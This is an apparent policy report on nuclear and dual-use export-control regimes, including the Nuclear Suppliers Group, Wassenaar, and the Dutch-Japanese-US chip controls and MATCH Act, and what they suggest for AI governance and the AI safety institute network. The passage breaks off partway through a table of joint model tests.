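India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to sell before the IAEA existed, and Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, notes that no safeguards applied to it. Safeguards are the inspections and material accounts the IAEA uses to check that a country has not moved nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons. The United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

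The Non-Proliferation Treaty already allowed members to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA safeguarded the material involved. Since 1971 a committee of exporters, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, had been working out which equipment this covered. But its list left out technology such as designs and know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. Even before the Indian test, American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if they thought France would sell the same goods without safeguards.

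Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting over a large public conference. The United States invited six other governments (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union), and talks began in London in 1975. The Soviet Union took part while most of the others were restricting exports to it through CoCom. The United States needed France above all, because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared looking like members of a "cartel" and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom. France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, so its rules could be no stricter than France would accept.

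### How sellers stopped competing on safeguards

Countries buying reactors could play sellers against one another, which gave an advantage to the seller with the loosest safeguards. In 1975, news of a loosely safeguarded West German deal with Brazil made American officials more anxious to start talks among the suppliers. France was also selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. If every seller demanded the same safeguards, buyers could not get looser terms elsewhere, so strict sellers would not lose contracts.

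In January 1978 fifteen governments, including Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, wrote to the IAEA to adopt identical guidelines. Most cited the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". The agency published the letters and guidelines that February as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (IAEA, 1978). The guidelines were not binding under international law, and each government had to apply them through its own laws. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted straight away that they did not yet have the laws to fully control technology transfers.

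France had by then backed out of the Pakistani sale, a decision Stewart dates to March 1977. The United States had pressed France bilaterally, so the club's rules can explain only part of that decision.

### What a buyer had to accept

The guidelines include a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The 1978 list covered reactors and their main parts, such as pressure vessels and control rods, along with heavy water, pure graphite, and plants for making fuel, reprocessing it or enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The machines that make low-enriched uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

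A buyer's government had to promise formally not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out another "peaceful" test. If the buyer passed the goods on, the recipient had to make the same promises. If a country imported an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant and built another of the same type within 20 years, suppliers would presume the second plant used the imported technology, and safeguards would apply to it as well.

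The guidelines also set a security standard. Suppliers sorted nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be to a thief, and the buyer had to provide at least the matching level of physical protection.

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Minimum protection in use and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 500 g or less | 1 kg or less | An area with controlled access |
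| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entry points |
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Category II measures, plus access only for people judged trustworthy, and guards in close contact with response forces |

The buyer's government was responsible for carrying out these measures but had to agree on the levels with the supplier. In 2013 the Group tied the requirement to the IAEA's security recommendations, so that the standard could change as the agency's advice did.

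This supplier condition comes close to being a safety norm. The 1978 text said that the protection levels should apply to all states, and most of the Group's members are themselves major importers of nuclear goods. When they buy, they must give the same assurances as outsiders, according to the Group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). CoCom's members never had to accept their own rules in this way. But the conditions on new sales guard only against misuse by buyers without nuclear weapons. Britain entered the 1975 talks determined to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and its military laboratories stayed outside the guidelines.

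For enrichment and reprocessing, the 1978 guidelines went little further than asking suppliers to "exercise restraint". A buyer of enrichment technology needed the supplier's consent to enrich above 20%, and suppliers were to encourage joint international plants in place of national ones. For much of the two decades after 1992, members argued about a firmer rule. Under the later version, in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, have no serious safeguards breach outstanding, run effective export controls, and meet agreed standards of physical protection. It must also have committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards and follow the accepted international safety conventions, so a group formed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also made reactor and plant safety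 a condition of its most sensitive sales.

Under the same text, suppliers should avoid sharing the designs and manufacturing methods of established enrichment technologies. A buyer should get working equipment that it cannot replicate and the information it needs to install and run the plant safely. An AI developer could similarly give an ally access to a model and its safety test results, but not the model's weights.

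### Inspecting everything a buyer does

Under the 1978 rules, safeguards covered only what a country had imported and what it derived from those imports. A government could let inspectors into a foreign-built reactor while running a home-built plant without inspections. Canada, Britain, the United States and the Soviet bloc had wanted inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards. The Soviet, Polish, Czechoslovak and East German governments sent extra letters in 1978 saying so.

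France would not agree to full-scope safeguards, because they were the core obligation of a treaty it rejected as discriminatory. In August 1975 Britain suggested an alternative that officials called "contamination", under which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would also come under safeguards. American officials thought France would dislike this almost as much. The full Group stopped meeting after September 1977, partly because the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing and partly because France feared more meetings would anger developing countries.

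The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led members to meet again in March 1991. France decided that year to join the treaty, which removed the main obstacle. In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, members agreed to make full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. The rule exempted existing contracts and items essential to the safe operation of an existing safeguarded plant, as NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes.

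Most members already demanded some version of this, and the United States had done so since 1978. But British officials noted at the time that the terms varied and that countries had applied them patchily. The agreement gave the sellers a common standard, and three years later the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed it at a conference that included many more buyers than sellers. The rule that most of the founders wanted came seventeen years after the first talks, and only after the holdout changed its mind about the treaty for its own reasons.

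### The rule against undercutting

In 1992 members also agreed on controls for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and vacuum furnaces. These have many ordinary customers, so a blanket demand for safeguards would make little sense. Instead, each government judges the risk of each sale. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), it should obtain a statement of where and how the customer will use the goods.

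Because members judge each sale case by case, a customer refused in one country can try the next, which may be tempted to make the sale. A member that refuses a licence therefore notifies the others, and they must consult it before approving a sale of the same kind of item. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a furnace to a trading company that it suspects of buying for a weapons programme, and the company then applies to Japan. Japanese officials will see the notice and have to ask Germany for its reasons before approving the sale.

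The second government may still approve the sale. The Group takes no collective decisions on licences, whereas any CoCom member could veto an exception. But the rule makes it hard to undercut a partner by accident or in secret, and it gives each government some assurance that refusing a sale will not hand it to a competitor. Members also gain intelligence, because a cluster of refusals may show what a country is trying to build. Under the 2016 guidelines, suppliers should be especially restrained in selling sensitive technology to a country where several members have refused exports to local buyers.

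The system relies on governments sending notices promptly. Members complained of delays in the early 1990s and moved to a computerised system. American auditors later found slow and incomplete reporting across four export control regimes, including this one, as Boese reported in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*.

### What made it work, and what AI lacks

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had a duty to one another not to export without safeguards, so the Group's guidelines mostly spelled out how to meet it. The IAEA did the checking, so sellers did not need their own inspectors, and buyers could accept inspections without opening their plants to a commercial rival or a foreign embassy. India had refused to let Cray's staff sit beside a supercomputer in Bangalore, while many countries accepted IAEA inspectors as routine.

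Suppliers could also respond to a violation long after the original sale, because a power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two and few countries can make all of their own. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, the Group's members must meet within a month to decide on a response, which may include ending supplies.

AI has only the last of these, and in a weaker form. Chips that a country has already bought keep working for years, so a supplier that cuts it off denies it more and newer chips but leaves its existing data centres running. Rented compute is more like reactor fuel, since the customer has to keep coming back for it. No treaty obliges governments to open frontier AI developers to international inspection, and no agency has the authority or staff to carry it out.

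The lack of an inspection agency may be the more serious gap. France took part in the Group for well over a decade without joining the treaty, and accepted IAEA safeguards on its exports throughout. Without the IAEA, the guidelines would have had no safeguards to trigger. The agency's inspectors can also weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but governments have not agreed on a measurement that would show whether a developer trained a model safely.

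Export controls assume, according to Evans, that governments can define the items they want to control, know whom to withhold them from, and control their transfer. Reactors and fuel meet all three conditions fairly well. So do chips, despite smuggling and thresholds that go out of date. Model weights do not meet the third, because people can send copies abroad electronically. Proposals to apply nuclear-style conditions to AI, such as Belfield's, therefore rely on controlling chips and are harder to apply to models that have already leaked.

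### Covert buyers

The strongest evidence against the Group comes from Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO and passed them to his government in 1974. He went home the next year to run its centrifuge programme. Because the trigger list covered only equipment specially designed for nuclear use, his buyers bought ordinary industrial parts from European firms and built the rest themselves.

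By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that change the frequency of an electricity supply. Lifts use them, and some high-frequency types can drive centrifuges. The Group was no longer holding full meetings, so in late 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports and asked other manufacturing countries, one at a time, to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Iraq later used similar purchases to make equipment that no member would have sold it. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, counts every known case in which peaceful supplies were diverted to weapons as a failure of export controls.

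Stewart replies that the club failed here because it had stopped meeting. He thinks that if it had continued, it would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods much sooner. The 1992 list closed the gap that Pakistan and Iraq had used, but Khan's network went on to supply other countries, including Libya. In 2004 the Group added a "catch-all" rule that lets governments block even unlisted goods if they may be intended for a weapons programme.

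There is another reason to doubt that more meetings would have stopped Pakistan. Britain avoided the Group partly because it did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening to improve its relations with Pakistan. Including a rival strengthened the common rules but made it harder to discuss particular buyers frankly. An AI club that included China would face the same trade-off.

Being denied nuclear technology does not seem to have caused Pakistan's enrichment programme, since Khan had supplied the designs before the suppliers first met and about three years before France cancelled the reprocessing plant. India's test also came before the Group existed. Exclusion may still have made both countries more determined to rely on themselves.

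### The exemption for India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted inspections of all its nuclear work, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. Russia still shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001, over the objections of 32 other governments. According to Boese, American officials called the shipment the clearest violation of a regime commitment, but the Group had no penalty to impose.

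In July 2005 the United States, which had done more than any other country to create the Group, announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation with India. Members agreed in September 2008 to allow exports to India's civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, though its military facilities remained closed to inspectors. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept a stronger inspection agreement for the civilian ones, follow the Group's export guidelines, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members must report the transfers they approve.

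The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime". It gave India most of the treaty's commercial benefits without the main obligation, to give up nuclear weapons. Importing fuel for power stations also lets India save more of its own uranium for bombs. Supporters can answer that more than thirty years of refusal had not disarmed India, while the exemption put more of its plants under inspection and brought a significant potential exporter into line with the guidelines. That is a reasonable defence of the bargain, but the precedent remains, because India, like Britain in 1958, had built the bomb first and then negotiated access from a stronger position.

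India and Pakistan have both applied to join the Group. The members have turned them down each time because neither belongs to the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can keep an applicant out. The argument for refusing is that giving full membership to countries that built weapons outside the treaty would weaken it, and the inspections depend on it. That argument looks less principled because the founders courted France while it was also outside the treaty. They needed France because it was a major exporter that could have wrecked the rules by staying out.

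A country can also adhere to the guidelines without joining the Group, by declaring to the IAEA that it will follow them. The Group will count this in the country's favour if it applies for membership, but adherence gives it no rights and no say in the next revision.

### The complaint of a cartel

French diplomats predicted in the 1970s that countries without a nuclear industry would see the Group as a cartel that held them back, and many did. Rich countries had written the terms of trade in secret and exempted their own weapons. In November 1975 the members discussed inviting "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. When meetings resumed in 1991, Russia still thought major customers should have been there.

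In the 2026 IAEA document, the Group replies that its members are carrying out duties under the treaty and want peaceful nuclear trade to grow. It says that few treaty members have ever had an order refused, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. The Group has also grown from seven members to 48, and now includes Mexico, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Brazil, which the United States hesitated to invite in the 1970s, and Argentina, which held the chair for 2025–26.

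These facts rebut the charge that the Group exists to protect its members' sales, since a commercial cartel would be unlikely to keep admitting competitors. They do less to rebut the charge about power, because most buyers still had no part in writing the conditions they must accept, and the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers can keep their weapons plants closed to the inspectors everyone else must admit.

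## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the smaller chip coalitions that bypassed it

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 as the main forum for controlling arms and dual-use goods. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no underlying treaty and no inspectors like the IAEA's to check compliance. Russia is also a member, which is a large part of why the United States and its allies now agree on new chip controls elsewhere.

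### A looser successor to CoCom

CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a replacement in November 1993 and kept their old controls in force during the talks, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They also wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology, which was hard to reconcile with another embargo against it. The new body is named after the Dutch town where governments agreed on it in December 1995. It started with 33 members and now has 42, but China has never joined.

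Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods, and they change the lists only by consensus. Their commitments are political and not legally binding. Each government writes both lists into its own law and decides which sales to approve.

| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The communist countries | Countries without full inspections | None named |
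| If another member opposes a dual-use sale | It could veto an exception | The seller must first consult any member that has refused a similar sale | The seller decides alone |
| What members report | Requests for exceptions | Refusals | Refusals, and approvals of the more sensitive items |

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, if Germany refuses to sell a machine tool, Japan can approve the same sale without asking why, and is only expected to tell the other members afterwards. By 2002 members had repeatedly tried and failed to name countries of concern, or even regions. A former head of the secretariat conceded that there had been "no spectacular results", but thought the situation would be worse without the arrangement.

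### What American auditors found in 2002

A club that depends on trust needs its members to report what they promised to, and outsiders can rarely check whether they do. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) is the best attempt at such a check. It took about a year and covered the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items. The auditors reviewed records of 951 refused exports that governments had reported, looked up when members had changed their laws, and interviewed officials of eight governments.

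Wassenaar was the only one of the four multilateral export control regimes with reporting deadlines. Members had to report a refusal to sell one of the more sensitive dual-use items within 60 days and summarise their other refusals every six months. They met these deadlines about 36% of the time. The secretariat objected that its database was incomplete and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. The figure covers 1997 to 2001, before most members could use a new electronic system, so reporting may have improved since.

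Reports of approved sales were even less useful. They arrived every six months and were too aggregated to show whether one member had sold what another had refused. For some chipmaking equipment, they omitted the machines' capabilities and intended use.

In each regime, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. Three countries accounted for two-thirds of all reports. Some members may have had nothing to report because they received few applications, or because officials had quietly told exporters not to apply, as officials in Australia, France and Japan did. The auditors could not say which explanation was right because they had no access to other governments' licensing files.

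The available American files show that between 1996 and 2001 the United States refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's list, to buyers in countries including China, India and Syria, and reported none of these refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that a buyer could turn into toxic agents. The State Department replied that it had no duty to report the refusals because it had made them for other reasons. The group's secretariat disagreed, and the department's paperwork showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the cases for chemical or biological weapons concerns. The United States reported more refusals overall than most members did, so the omission was probably due more to confusion than to bad faith. Since a member that reported more than most still left out 27 cases, a lack of reports from other members proves little about whether they refused licences.

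Members also took months to adopt the agreed lists. The European Union put the Wassenaar changes of December 2000 into law within three months, and Japan adopted each regime's changes within six. The United States took 15 months to finish. No regime tracked when its members adopted changes. In January 2002, the United States raised its supercomputer limit to 190,000 Mtops while the common Wassenaar threshold stayed at 28,000. Several members accused it of acting alone, and the others did not agree to the new figure until September.

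The State Department replied that the audit had found no shortcomings that mattered for non-proliferation, and said it knew of no case in which a buyer had exploited a delay. It thought briefings on smuggling trends and front companies were more useful than licensing records. GAO answered that nobody could know whether buyers had exploited delays, because nobody recorded them. GAO's argument was stronger, although a missing record is weaker evidence of a problem than a diverted shipment.

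Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on this scale. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) says members continued to exchange information on transfers, but gives no figures for how many reported or how promptly. An AI club whose members promised to share test results would need deadlines and someone with access to each member's own records.

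### The control that caught the defenders

European firms had been selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 Wassenaar members responded by adding controls related to "intrusion software" to the dual-use rules. They defined it as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run someone else's instructions. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software and the technology (know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself.

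Security researchers saw at once that the controls could cover their own work. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser often proves it by writing a short program that exploits it, and such a program fits the definition of intrusion software. The researcher then explains the attack to the browser's maker so that the maker can fix the flaw. If the maker is in another country, that explanation could count as exporting know-how for developing intrusion software. The researcher might need a licence, and users would stay exposed while an official considered the application. A multinational company could face the same question when its security staff in different countries discussed an attack.

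The European Union applied the control from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to do the same, and received more than 200 comments, nearly all of them critical. That autumn, legal uncertainty about Japan's version of the control led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest in which researchers demonstrated flaws in mobile phones so that manufacturers could fix them. Supporters of the control replied that much of the trouble lay in the American draft, which went further than the agreed text. They were partly right, but the definition that described both attackers and defenders was in the agreed text itself.

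The United States shelved its draft and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the control on tools to focus on systems for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States published its own version in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original decision.

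AI safety work has the same difficulty. A tester who warns developers by showing how to get dangerous biological advice out of a model has also written instructions for doing it. Governments that put AI know-how on a control list could stop testers in one member country from alerting developers in another, unless they exempted such warnings from the start. The supercomputer rules avoided this problem because they controlled machines rather than know-how.

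### Blocked updates and matching national lists

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia's invasion in February 2022 severely affected the work of all three, according to SIPRI. All three decide by consensus, so Russia could block any addition to their control lists, including controls on technology its own army wanted. It could also keep out new members, and The Geopost reports that it has blocked Montenegro's application.

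Wassenaar members continued to revise their export controls in 2025, updating entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropping some temperature sensors. The chair's statement mentions no change to the entries on chips.

Governments that wanted new controls therefore adopted them separately. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and Britain all introduced national controls within about two years, according to the legal analysis website Mondaq. In May 2024 EU ministers asked for a way to put into EU law the controls whose "formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as the trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, put it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The European Commission found one in 2025. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), this was the first time since the invasion of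 Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

It did so again in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the new EU list includes some advanced computing chips, machines that clean silicon wafers, and equipment for developing and inspecting the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Some of the changes follow decisions the regimes made in 2025, and others follow extra commitments that EU countries accepted within Wassenaar. So officials still use the arrangement to draft controls, even when the members cannot formally adopt them.

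In September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to copy its export controls. The Commerce Department imposed worldwide licence requirements on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking machines, and the know-how for a new type of transistor, but it waived the requirement for shipments to any country that it lists as having an equivalent control on the same item. Britain and Japan were among the first to qualify for this exception, called Implemented Export Controls.

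This works much like the climate club that Nordhaus modelled. A government that bears the cost of a control gets easier trade with the largest supplier, while one that stays out faces paperwork and delay. Participants don't need to reach consensus, and Russia has no vote. But Washington alone judges whether a control is equivalent, and the entry requirement covers only what a country denies to others. A country can qualify by restricting its exports of quantum computers, even if it handles its own carelessly.

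### Chipmaking machines

Chipmaking equipment was the hardest test of this approach, because the United States does not make the most important kind, the lithography machines that print a chip's circuits. ASML's most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its older immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water to sharpen the image, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer several times.

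The US export controls on China of October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their customers. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding, but they never published its terms, and each then acted under its own law.

| Government | What it controls | From |
|---|---|---|
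| United States | Advanced AI chips, equipment for advanced factories, and Americans' work at those factories | October 2022 |
| Japan | 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | The more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools | September 2023 |
| Netherlands | Two older immersion models, which Washington had already restricted | September 2024 |

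The Dutch government had separately kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, and ASML has never shipped one there. Japan's rules require individual licences for most destinations and make it easier to sell to 42 friendly countries and regions, but they do not name China.

The three sets of controls left gaps. Nearly a year passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and Chinese factories used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to more than a quarter in 2023. ASML said that much of this was a backlog of older orders, so stockpiling explains only part of the increase. Still, GAO had warned about this kind of delay between members, and in this case there is a record of the purchases.

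Servicing is a larger gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think the most advanced tools in China would stop working within a year without this work. The American rules of 2022 barred Americans from doing it at advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could continue at many of them.

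Washington has used both incentives and pressure to close these gaps. In December 2024 it extended American controls to some chipmaking tools that foreign firms build with American technology, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. Some members of Congress thought this was too lenient. Senator Pete Ricketts argued that American limits were stricter than those of close allies, which put "American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

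### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, Ricketts and three other senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). As introduced, the bill would work in stages.

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment that China and other adversaries cannot make in sufficient volume and quality. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine.
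2. The departments would start talks at once with each ally that makes such equipment, and would consider what incentives to offer.
3. After 150 days they would certify whether each ally had matched the American controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally had not, Commerce would have to apply American controls to that country's machines itself, and refuse licences for servicing them at the Chinese factories that the bill covers.
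5. Commerce could lift those controls once the ally adopted its own, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

The bill would claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that has any American content or contains a chip made using American technology. It would also replace much of the present company-by-company approach. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials now examine each subsidiary of a restricted firm such as Huawei or the chipmaker SMIC separately and may approve some sales. The bill would cover subsidiaries automatically and block the most important equipment from going anywhere in China except to existing factories owned by foreign companies.

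The Dutch government has fought the bill since at least June, when ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. The last two reports come from Chinese state outlets with an interest in publicising the quarrel, but the minister made these statements in public.

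Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls had no leakage, which is hard to reconcile with the servicing gap unless he meant only that companies obeyed the existing rules.

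Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and two of the company's main suppliers are German.

The quarrel resembles CoCom's dispute over China in 1957, when Washington could not stop its allies from selling goods they made themselves. It may be able to now, because ASML's machines depend on American parts, such as the EUV light source, which comes from San Diego. That dependence gives the United States more power over its partners than it had in CoCom, but it also gives them more reason to remove American parts.

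Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence budget, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected Congress to support further limits on China, which had become more popular after a controversy over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips, much as the Toshiba affair had increased support for controls under CoCom.

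The bill and the national controls it would tighten only restrict access to technology. None of them requires a Dutch, Japanese or American company to test an AI model or protect its weights.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales only pushes Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. He has an interest in saying so, since China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, but his claim is still worth checking against the order of events.

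China's programme to build its own chip industry began before the export controls of 2022 and 2023. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, set targets for replacing imports. By the summer of 2022, before the October rules, SMIC was making chips of the 7-nanometre class, a few generations behind the best. It made them on imported DUV machines, after American pressure had cut it off from EUV.

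The export controls seem to have enlarged China's effort to supply its own chip industry. In 2024 the state launched a third round of its chip fund worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The revenue of Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Before the controls, a Chinese factory had little reason to risk its output on an unproven local machine when it could buy a better foreign one. Once foreign supply became uncertain, local toolmakers gained customers and could improve their machines by watching them run in real factories.

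China's work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the strongest evidence that denying a country technology can lead it to start a parallel programme. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The state project behind it had begun about six years earlier, around the time the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering an EUV machine to China. Taiwan and South Korea, which have the world's most advanced chip factories and can buy freely from ASML, have not tried to build such machines. The comparison is imperfect because neither has China's size or its rivalry with Washington, and Beijing might have funded the project even if it could have bought the machines.

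China's chip industry can also progress faster and still be far behind. Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests that the controls have limited how many chips China can make, even as its toolmakers have grown. A supporter of the controls can accept nearly everything Dassen says and still think them worthwhile, if the years gained matter more than the industry the controls helped to build.

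The MATCH Act would increase both the gains and the losses in that trade-off. A ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese factories already own, so it could cut output much sooner than a ban on new sales. It would also give every Chinese chipmaker an urgent reason to replace foreign tools, including older ones it would otherwise have kept for years. Under the bill as introduced, the restrictions depend on whether China could make a given tool when the bill became law. If Chinese firms later learned to make that tool well, the allies would still have to refuse to sell it, and would lose the business without denying China anything.

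## The international network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an allied body founded in November 2024, exists mainly to work out how governments should test AI models, which none of the chip controls requires members to do. It is not a compute club, since it gives its members no chips and puts no limits on sales to outsiders. Its members try to agree on how to measure what advanced AI models can do, and any common safety rule with a pass mark would need such an agreement.

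### What the institutes do and who belongs

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI. Britain set up the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute's pre-release tests of frontier models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute is a research body without regulatory powers and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

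The American institute founded the network, which first met in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are rich US allies, and Kenya is the only African member. The network grew out of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but have no seats of their own in the network.

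China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Shortly before the network first met, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered which countries should belong. It expected a group of like-minded countries to work quickly and have plenty of expertise, but to have little legitimacy elsewhere. It thought such a group best suited to sensitive questions such as safety thresholds for frontier models. Adding China would slow the work but could build trust, so the paper suggested starting with subjects such as incident response plans. The United States and China have since chosen much the same subject for a hotline they are planning outside the network.

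### Dropping the word "safety"

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. It would help industry develop voluntary standards. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

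The members explain the new focus differently. The British announcement says better measurement will build public trust and so help people adopt AI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the United States takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

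The change of name altered the network's work less than it might seem. Its first joint test, in 2024, was already about methods and was not meant to produce new findings on safety. American participation did change. The United States has dropped the word "safety", and although it helped to lead the first test, it is missing from the lists of participants in the next two. It still has a large influence on the network's methods. It hosted the San Diego meeting after those tests, and its draft guidelines became the main foundation for the network's own.

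### Three joint tests

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Participants | The three leaders, with advice from other members | Nine members, without the United States | Nine members, without the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, some of them open |
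| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking exercises |

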